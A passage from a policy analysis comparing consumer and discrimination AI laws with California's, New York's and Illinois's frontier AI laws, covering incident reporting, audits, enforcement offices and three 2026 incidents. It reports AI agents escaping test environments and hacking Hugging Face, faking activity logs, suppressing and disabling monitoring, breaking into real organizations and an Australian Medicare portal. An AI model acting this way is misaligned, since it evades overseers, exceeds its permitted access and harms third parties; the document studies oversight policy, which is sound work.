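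The frontier laws' reporting deadlines are much shorter: 72 hours in New York and Illinois, usually 15 days in California, and 24 hours in all three states when lives are in danger. New York's deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident.

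New York's 72-hour deadline cannot have come from SB 53, because it was already in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists the deadline among the provisions that survived the negotiations, in which legislators replaced most of the bill. SB 1047 had used the same deadline in 2024.

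The incident-reporting duties in both discrimination and frontier AI laws probably come from cybersecurity law. Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report certain security breaches within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The amended RAISE Act puts its new AI office in that department and also counts the 72 hours from "a determination". Colorado's phrase "without unreasonable delay" is also standard in data breach laws. The drafters of frontier laws chose the faster version of the duty.

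### Audits

Colorado's act required no independent audit. It mentioned audits only in an exemption for banks whose regulators already imposed equivalent duties, including regular audits for discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144, a discrimination law from 2021, does offer a precedent. It bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and requires them to publish a summary of the audit.

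Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, a large developer must hire an auditor every year starting in 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies away. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

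Like New York City's hiring law, these rules require a yearly independent audit and a published summary. But California's SB 1047 would also have required yearly independent audits, and MultiState notes that early drafts of New York's RAISE Act included them before negotiators took them out. Illinois drafters could therefore have taken the audit requirement from those bills without looking at hiring law.

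The audits also differ. A New York City auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each race and sex. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The Illinois auditor could catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but the act does not require the auditor to repeat the test or judge its quality.

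### Size limits and enforcement

A Colorado deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it used the system as intended and did not train the system on its own data. It still had to use reasonable care and notify consumers.

The frontier threshold of 10^26 computing operations works differently, as a rough measure of danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold to determine which models developers had to report to the federal government, and SB 1047 also adopted it. The $500 million revenue threshold, like Colorado's employee limit, puts the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information and report incidents, but SB 53's civil-penalty clause covers only large ones. New York also exempts academic institutions,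 which California does not do explicitly, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Frontier legislators followed common state practice, rather than discrimination laws in particular, in giving enforcement to the attorney general alone. Most state privacy acts have the same rule, and industry groups usually insist on it because it prevents private lawsuits. Colorado's privacy act also gives power to district attorneys, as did an early draft of the state's AI act. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms that private parties cannot sue under New York's law. The engrossed Illinois bill also rules out private suits, but it lets the state's emergency-management agency fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement.

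Frontier AI laws do not include Colorado's defense for companies that follow a standard. In Colorado, a company that found and fixed its own violation had a defense in court if it also complied with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. One accepted way to find the violation was adversarial testing, or red teaming, a computer security practice that frontier developers had made prominent. Colorado's discrimination law therefore included an idea associated with AI safety.

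The closest equivalent to Colorado's defense in the frontier laws concerns federal law. California can designate a federal reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's rules on incident reports. The engrossed Illinois bill extends this to the whole act, provided that the federal rule also requires independent audits. Colorado's exemptions for banks and federally approved systems use very similar wording. This is the closest verbal match between Colorado's act and the frontier laws outside the definition of AI, but it is a stock legal formula for letting one set of rules stand in for another. The purposes also differ, since Colorado's defense rewarded a company for careful internal work, while California's clause spares it from reporting under two systems.

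### What each kind of law has that the other lacks

Frontier AI laws include none of the rights that Colorado's AI discrimination law gave individuals. Rights to an explanation, a correction and an appeal depend on a decision about an identifiable person. When a model contributes to a cyberattack, there is no such decision to appeal, and the people it might harm do not know beforehand that they will be affected.

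Frontier laws rely instead on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel, like the one Connecticut later required, and give the employee monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

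Colorado's 2024 act had no whistleblower protection, and New York left it out of its final law. Illinois's engrossed bill includes it but lacks California's provisions on lawsuits, so employees in Illinois would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Outsiders can often detect discrimination, for example from a pattern in who gets hired, but only employees may know that a developer ignored a dangerous test result.

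Frontier AI laws also include rules on internal use, and New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of oversight. Colorado's act has no similar provisions.

### Would devices for frequent harms work against rare ones?

Skeptics can object that legal tools effective against biased hiring software may fail against catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare, sudden and hard to measure. This objection is stronger than the claim that drafters of frontier AI laws borrowed little from discrimination laws.

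Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the software advances 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths that federal agencies use as a rough warning sign. Chance would almost never produce such a gap with this many applicants. An auditor can calculate the gap from ordinary records, and the employer can change the software before the next round of hiring.

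A developer testing for catastrophe usually has no such data. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is about one in 1,000, and a rate just under it would still produce nearly 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. SB 53's definition of an incident includes a model that deceives its developer outside a test, so legislators knew that good behavior in tests may not continue outside them.

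Late reporting is a bigger problem for frontier AI than for discrimination. A report that arrives 90 days after a company discovers discrimination can still help the next applicants, and sometimes the rejected ones. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the frontier laws require harm to have happened already; the exception is deception by the model. Stealing a frontier model's weights does not by itself qualify if nobody has been hurt.

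The objection is weaker against legal tools that do not depend on measuring harm. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and an employee can report that managers overruled a safety team, even if no disaster has occurred. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants also deal with rare disasters and rely heavily on procedures, inspections and reports of near misses.

No one has shown that the requirements in Colorado's 2024 AI act work against biased hiring tools. The act never took effect, so no company filed a notice of discrimination under it and no court applied its duty of care. Legislators drafting frontier AI laws could have borrowed ideas from the act, but they would have had no evidence of how well those ideas worked.

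Reports of near misses would address part of the objection, and New York legislators voted to require them in June 2025. Their version of the RAISE Act required developers to report stolen model weights and serious failures of their controls, even when nobody had been injured, if these were demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition of a reportable incident with California's.

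## Can agencies that enforce consumer AI laws oversee frontier developers?

Frontier laws give states new information about AI developers, but state officials must understand it and act on it. States have mostly assigned this work to existing offices, including the attorneys general who enforce most consumer AI laws. If staff in these offices learn from consumer cases how to oversee frontier developers, then consumer laws help govern catastrophic risk even if they don't influence the text of frontier statutes.

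### How much of the work is the same?

| What frontier oversight requires | What consumer enforcement already provides | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a developer followed its frontier AI framework | Practice in comparing companies' promises with their conduct | Large |
| Making a reluctant developer answer questions | Subpoenas and settlement negotiations | Large |
| Working with other states | Joint letters and suits by attorneys general | Large |
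| Updating rules as models change | Rule-writing on privacy and automated decisions | Some |
| Hearing from insiders | Complaint websites, built mainly for customers | Some |
| Keeping secret reports secure | Confidential case files | Some |
| Reading model evaluations | Outside experts hired for a case | Little |
| Acting within hours | Emergency court orders, which usually take days | Little |

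The skills needed to enforce consumer law and oversee frontier developers overlap most in checking whether companies keep their promises. SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted, so an official enforcing it mostly compares what a company published with what it did. Consumer lawyers do the same in false-advertising cases.

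The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the extra safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for on models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant only models that could also work alone for long periods. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the act lets a company choose its own plan and requires it to be honest about that plan.

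Consumer lawyers know how to argue about what an ambiguous promise would mean to a reasonable reader, but judging whether Codex could work alone for long periods takes someone who tests models. Few consumer protection offices employ such a person.

Reading evaluations is even harder because there is so much data. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators in August 2026 that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs to find three incidents in which its models broke into real organizations, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). OpenAI was examining about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data, using some 7,000 graphics processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos*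 (2026). At that rate, the $46,190 that Colorado gave its law department for the state's 2026 consumer act would pay for a little over two hours of computing.

To check a developer's review without repeating it, a regulator needs someone who can tell which logs to ask for, whether a test was too easy, and what a summary leaves out. One or two good engineers might be enough, but a state would have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire them.

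Secrecy is another problem. SB 53 requires the state to restrict summaries of internal-use risk to staff with a specific need to know. Consumer offices also protect trade secrets while they investigate, but their investigations normally end publicly, with a complaint or an announced settlement. If a case depended on how a model had helped with a biological weapon, lawyers would have to keep much of the evidence secret even after they won.

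Consumer offices are least prepared for work that must be done within hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests that SB 53's 24-hour reporting duty lets the state respond quickly to emergencies, but this is true only if the official who receives the report understands it and can act on it. SB 53 doesn't let officials order a developer to shut down a model. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Newsom has ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents.

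A developer may also discover an incident late. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests, according to KQED. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have helped during the attack.

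### Who receives the reports and who sues

| State | Receives incident reports | Can sue | Start | Charges large developers for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois | State emergency-management agency | Attorney general | Signed July 2026; outside audits from 2028 | Yes |

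None of the three states sends incident reports to a consumer agency. Emergency managers are a reasonable choice if speed matters most, because they already have people on duty at night. New York's financial regulator has other advantages. It already receives breach reports from banks and insurers, routinely inspects companies, and punishes poor security. In January 2025, PayPal agreed to pay the regulator $2 million over cybersecurity failures. Experience with consumer AI laws would mainly help the lawyers who sue, and they may hear about an incident only after another agency has assessed it.

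California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes incident reports and internal-risk summaries through a confidential online portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can also use the portal. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, according to the act's text on Counsel Stack. Either Cal OES or the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Both offices must also publish yearly reports starting January 1, 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

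California has published little about how many people do this work or what it costs. The state's cybersecurity center has a second role that could affect how it treats developers. On the day of the August hearing, Newsom announced an AI cyber-defense program there. An OpenAI official told legislators the company was ready to support the program and had offered several states, including California, up to $1 million in free use of its models for security testing. Guru said California was one of the first two states to join an Anthropic program that gives governments credits and training, and that the state's security staff had found 40 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's ordinary models.

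This help is useful, and it gives state staff practice with the models they may later have to judge. But it also puts an office responsible for reading reports on OpenAI and Anthropic close to a program that depends on the companies' goodwill. Consumer agencies have less of this problem because they rarely need free services from the companies they investigate.

### Four consumer offices compared

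California's privacy agency most resembles a specialist AI regulator. Voters created it in 2020 and guaranteed it $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. It writes rules, audits companies and fines them. In 2025 it fined Honda $632,500 and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million over privacy violations. But it was slow to write its rules on automated decisions. It published early drafts in 2023, narrowed them after objections from businesses and Newsom, and finished in September 2025. Companies don't have to comply with the parts on automated decisions until January 2027. If a frontier regulator took as long to revise a threshold, developers would release several generations of models in the meantime.

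The Texas attorney general has more experience fighting large technology companies. Ken Paxton set up a privacy team in 2024, and that July Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of facial-recognition data. The state's narrow 2025 AI law gave the office investigative powers over AI systems and required it to run an online complaint page. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the office in November 2026, along with those in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas and Ohio, so Paxton's successor may use these powers differently. Career lawyers usually stay when an attorney general leaves, so the office should keep some of its experience.

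Colorado's attorney general has broad duties but only 0.4 of a new position to carry them out, and the xAI case has suspended enforcement. The office has written rules under the state's privacy act and must write more for the 2026 AI act. Writing these rules can give it experience in defining what counts as a software-assisted decision, but it has no AI act cases to learn from yet.

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, inside the Department of Commerce. The office studies AI, recommends laws and can agree to relax some rules for a company that tests a product under supervision. Its study of AI in mental health led to the state's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots. Utah's consumer-protection division and attorney general handle enforcement. HB 286 would have sent frontier incident reports to the office, a sensible choice because its staff spend their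 time asking companies how their systems work. But companies cooperate with the office partly because they want something from it, such as relaxed rules, and a developer that hides a loss of control will not apply for an agreement.

Each of these offices could handle part of a case involving a frontier developer. California's agency writes technical rules, Texas has litigators, and Utah has staff whose main job is to understand AI products. None was set up to test whether a model can help make a weapon or evade its developer's control.

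### The enforcement record

Texas brought the state case that comes closest to a dispute over a model evaluation. In September 2024 Paxton settled an investigation of Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 summaries, and Paxton's office believed the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years it must disclose how it defines and calculates such figures, or hire an independent auditor to check them. Cooper and colleagues cite the settlement as a sign that Republican attorneys general also pursue misuses of AI.

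By the 3/*n* rule, Pieces would have needed to test about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support its claim with 95% confidence. A consumer lawyer can ask how many summaries the company tested, and can ask the same kind of question of a frontier developer that claims its model almost never helps with a dangerous request. But the settlement required only disclosure or an audit. Paxton did not publish a corrected error rate, so the case is weak evidence that a consumer office can evaluate a model itself.

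New York City has a worse record of enforcing its hiring software law, Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023 and relied on complaints to find violations. It received two complaints in two years, according to the New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department checked 32 companies and found one that did not comply, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 help line, and 75% never reached the department.

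Earlier academic work had suggested the same weakness. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) looked at 391 employers and found published bias audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge whether it covers their software, so a missing audit may be legal, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether it is.

Relying on complaints would work even less well for frontier oversight, because the public cannot see a developer's internal tests, whereas a rejected applicant at least knows that she applied. New York City's experience also shows that a consumer office does not gain technical skill just because a legislature gives it an AI law to enforce.

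The public record under SB 53 is short. California's attorney general has announced no penalty under the act and no action on the Midas Project's allegation, though his office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The office may lack staff, consider the claim weak or still be investigating. In August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that the act left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

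California has nevertheless used consumer law to sue a frontier developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16, almost four months after the company disclosed the attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law can treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

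Bonta's main claim is a familiar one in consumer protection. He alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published.

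The complaint is direct evidence that consumer enforcement lawyers can work on frontier cases. It lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, including Nicklas Akers, who has led the office's consumer-protection section, and Stacey Schesser, who has led its privacy unit.

The complaint also shows how much a state can learn by subpoenaing a frontier developer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as a charge of repeated obstruction. But Bonta also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the state's questions produced a more useful number than anything Cal OES has released. The court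 has not ruled on the claims, and Pusateri says OpenAI has worked constructively with Bonta's office.

Florida, which has no full frontier law, used similar authority to go further. Its Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Attorney General James Uthmeier, a Republican, also asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted the injunction, someone would have to decide what counts as adequate oversight without guidance from Florida's consumer statute.

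These cases support a narrower conclusion than advocates of consumer AI laws might want, because Texas, California and Florida all acted under general consumer-protection or nuisance law, which is decades older than any AI statute. The skill that carried over came from advertising and privacy cases. New York City's law, the only AI-specific one with a long public record, produced little enforcement for staff to learn from.

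### Could the same auditors serve both fields?

States may need fewer experts on staff if they can rely on outside auditors. California enacted two laws in 2026 that could help create such auditors. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 deals with independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to assess whether a frontier developer manages its risks adequately.

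Both bills changed as they went through the legislature, but their 2025 versions show what they were meant to do. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required auditors to enroll with a state agency before conducting audits required by state law, and let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Enrolling would not have involved an examination. SB 813 would have had the attorney general choose private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a defense in some injury lawsuits.

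Auditors of hiring software and auditors of frontier models both need rules against conflicts of interest, a duty to keep records, and a way for the state to remove dishonest firms. One registry can provide these for both. These safeguards matter even more for frontier models, which few organizations can audit. OpenAI told legislators that it was not evaluating itself after the Hugging Face attack because it had outside reviewers, naming the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research. But OpenAI arranged those reviews itself, and a reviewer that needs a developer's cooperation for its next project has a reason to soften its criticism. CrowdStrike also sells security services, so auditors may have other business interests to disclose.

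The testing overlaps much less. A hiring auditor needs applicant records and some statistics. A frontier auditor may need to know how a model behaves when it has no sign of being monitored, or whether it gives real help to someone making a pathogen. A registry that listed both under one title could lead a developer's directors, or a judge, to think that a firm with ten years of bias audits was qualified to assess biological risk. California could avoid this by listing auditors by specialty, much as doctors hold the same license but are certified separately in fields such as surgery.

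Chatbot audits are better preparation for frontier oversight. Since SB 53 requires no outside audits, the child-safety audits under SB 1119 may give California's auditors their first regular AI work. To check whether a chatbot responds safely to a child in crisis, an auditor has to try many conversations, look for ways around the safeguards and judge open-ended answers. Frontier testers work similarly when they try to get dangerous help from a model. The company paying for the chatbot audit may also have trained the underlying model.

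A state that licenses private verifiers still needs technical expertise, because someone in government has to judge whether each verifier is competent. If the attorney general does this, a lawyer trained on consumer cases will need technical advice. But assessing a dozen verifiers is easier than assessing every new model, and a state could have its few experts review one verifier's past work in detail instead of spreading them over every developer.

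### Does capacity grow with use or spread too thin?

The record of Attorney General Bonta's office is the best evidence that capacity grows with use. In 2025 the office sent businesses advisories about AI and wrote to 12 leading AI companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children. In January 2026 it began investigating sexual images people had made with xAI's Grok. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists these actions alongside the office's questions to OpenAI about cyberattacks. By the time of the attack, the office already had lawyers who knew the company.

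Contacts among attorneys general developed in a similar way. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter* reports that after a joint letter from many states about children and chatbots, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, met with OpenAI in 2025 and wrote to its board. They reminded the board that its plan to restructure the company was subject to their review, and urged it to "amplify safety." Jennings let the plan go ahead that October, with terms that included a safety committee in the nonprofit parent that could halt the release of a model. Her power came from charity law, but the same discussions with OpenAI also covered the chatbot complaints. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of attorneys general, again including Bonta, asked Congress to regulate large AI models.

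The list of Bonta's activities also supports the opposite view. His office is preparing to enforce SB 1119 and SB 867, a law on toys with chatbots, while investigating Grok, suing OpenAI and opposing federal preemption. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT when California filed its suit. Each of these cases needs lawyers who could otherwise oversee frontier developers, and a child's death will usually take priority over an incomplete safety framework. Thomas McClellan of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told the August hearing that state and local bodies are short of people qualified to manage complex systems. A new consumer law doesn't reduce that shortage unless the legislature also pays for staff.

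An office's size probably determines which effect is stronger. California can put eight lawyers on one case, and The Criterion AI, a blog, reports that Bonta is building an in-house AI program, though its account has little detail and no reliable staff figure. If a developer had an incident in Colorado, the same person might have to choose between investigating it and handling a backlog of cases from rejected job applicants. Small offices can ease this problem by joining multistate cases, in which a large state hires the experts and the others share the evidence.

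An agency's funding matters as much as its size. Charging large frontier developers for oversight, as New York and Illinois will, keeps frontier work from competing with consumer cases for funds, at least on paper. A legislature that wanted consumer laws to build frontier capacity could fund a technical team for lawyers in both fields to use.

Federal technical staff could fill some of the gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff can work with classified information about weapons, which state consumer lawyers normally cannot see. OpenAI told California legislators that it had begun sharing lessons from the Hugging Face attack with the center and its British counterpart. It would be wasteful for each state to build its own center.

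But states cannot rely on the center's help to enforce their laws. The center answers to the same department that Trump ordered to list "onerous" state AI laws. California may send SB 53 reports to Washington, but it cannot require federal officials to analyze them or send anything back. A new administration could also end the center's testing, and a state that depended on it could lose technical advice in the middle of a case.

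At the August hearing, an Anthropic representative suggested another arrangement, in which California would fund organizations to build tests on simulated versions of the state's critical networks, possibly with help from the national laboratories, several of which are in California. State lawyers would then have results that did not come only from the developer, and the same testers could examine consumer chatbots between frontier releases. Anthropic would also benefit, because it could use the tests on its own models, so the state would need to keep some of them secret from the companies.

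## Would consumer AI laws have reached the dangerous incidents of 2026?

A California official said that SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack. On that reading, the law did not reach the best-known frontier incident of its first year. The state later sued OpenAI over the attack under consumer and nuisance law. Consumer AI laws might not have reached the attack either. Three incidents from 2026 have enough published detail for a comparison.

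### The three incidents

During an internal test of hacking skill in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never planned to release.

Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The earliest break-in was in April. The models were doing hacking exercises, and Anthropic had wrongly told them that they had no internet access, so they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the most serious case exposed a database with several hundred rows of real data.

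On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not email the Australian government until September 10.

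### Four laws, three incidents

The table assumes that Colorado's 2024 act had taken effect, because it was the strictest discrimination law.

| Law | Does it cover the company? | Does it cover the incidents? | Duty to report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 24-205 (discrimination) | Only for systems used in consequential decisions | No | None here | None here |
| California's SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Only for chatbots it offers to users | No | None here | None here |
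| California's Unfair Competition Law | Yes | Possibly, through the company's promises and practices | None | $2,500 per violation |
| SB 53 (frontier) | Yes | Officials say no for Hugging Face; unlikely for the others | 15 days from discovery, if covered | Up to $1 million per violation, if covered |

Colorado's act would not have reached the incidents, because none of the agents helped decide whether someone got a job, a loan or a home. Its duty to notify the attorney general covered only discrimination. An agent that stole a thousand job applications without ranking any of them would also have fallen outside the act.

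Chatbot laws protect the people who talk to a chatbot, and no member of the public was talking to these agents. The child-safety audits that California now requires wouldn't have helped with the Hugging Face attack either, because the main model was not a product. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part, but OpenAI was testing it with reduced safeguards, so an audit of the ordinary version would have revealed little about its behavior in the test.

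California's Unfair Competition Law does better because it has no list of covered decisions or products. It prohibits illegal or fraudulent business practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 known incidents he cites as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. It would owe far more if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled.

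Bonta's deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public about its testing. To bring the same claim against Anthropic, a state would have to find a similar promise that Anthropic broke. Otherwise it would have to argue that careless testing is unfair in itself, which is harder when the victims are businesses that never bought anything from Anthropic. A claim over the Medicare breach would face the same difficulty, and the victim there is a foreign government.

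General consumer law can still support investigations that the AI-specific laws do not. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs over possible dangers to consumers. Iowa's attorney general also leads a 15-state group, including Texas and Utah, that wants information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. None of these offices had to show that an AI agent had made a decision about a consumer before asking questions.

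### Why SB 53 did not clearly apply

Nobody was hurt in any of the three incidents, so only SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide that category into three conditions and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack.

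One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, according to Mission Local, the evaluation group METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes this condition easier to meet.

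The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior." KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to produce an attack on a real company.

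The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with little financial damage and no injuries far removed from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. But the condition concerns risk, and a small attack can be evidence of a larger one to come. A lawyer for the state could point out that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said that highly capable agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed.

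On August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the attack did not meet the threshold. His conclusion may still be right, but he reached it before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports on August 26 and before there was public evidence about the faked logs. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local only that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

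The other two incidents are weaker candidates. Anthropic says none of its models deliberately tried to escape the test environment. One kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real, which is alarming, but it was not deceiving Anthropic. The agent in Australia got around the government's restrictions, but SB 53 concerns the developer's restrictions.

A later disclosure fits the definition better than any of the three. According to Bonta's complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI said in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, only the condition about catastrophic risk would remain in dispute.

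### When a report would have been due

Even if SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face attack, its reporting deadline would have made no difference. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, so its report would have been due by August 4, but it told the public on July 21.

An earlier deadline could have mattered more. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent posting unauthorized messages and found instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant these findings were. If the law had required a report of the first unauthorized access, whether or not it harmed an outsider, the report would have been due by mid-June, almost four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. It is unclear whether Cal OES would have understood the warning better than OpenAI did.

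Anthropic found its three incidents on July 24. On July 27 it told its testing partner and the affected organizations, except one that it still had not reached when it published an account on July 30. It moved much faster than a 15-day deadline would have required, but the first breach was already about three months old. A reporting duty that starts at discovery gives developers no reason to look for incidents sooner, and it can even reward them for not looking.

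California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but the two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs. A law that puts the duty on the victim doesn't help when the victim is unaware of the breach. SB 53 requires incident reports too, but they go to Cal OES, not to the victim.

### Did anyone report to California?

There is no public evidence that either company filed an incident report under SB 53. Neither OpenAI's first disclosure, on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026), nor Anthropic's July account mentions one. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those authorities could have included California's.

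The public cannot check, because these reports are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it will not confirm or deny its investigations. The state's first anonymized yearly summary will show whether any company's report counted as an incident in 2026, but not which company filed it.

Most of what the public knows came from companies that chose to publish it or from reviewers they chose to admit. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity by OpenAI's agents, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Infobae, but outsiders have detailed accounts of only a few cases.

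### Harms that frontier laws miss

The comparison so far favors frontier laws because all three incidents are the kind of event those laws were written for. Consumer laws would look much better if the incidents had been chatbot conversations.

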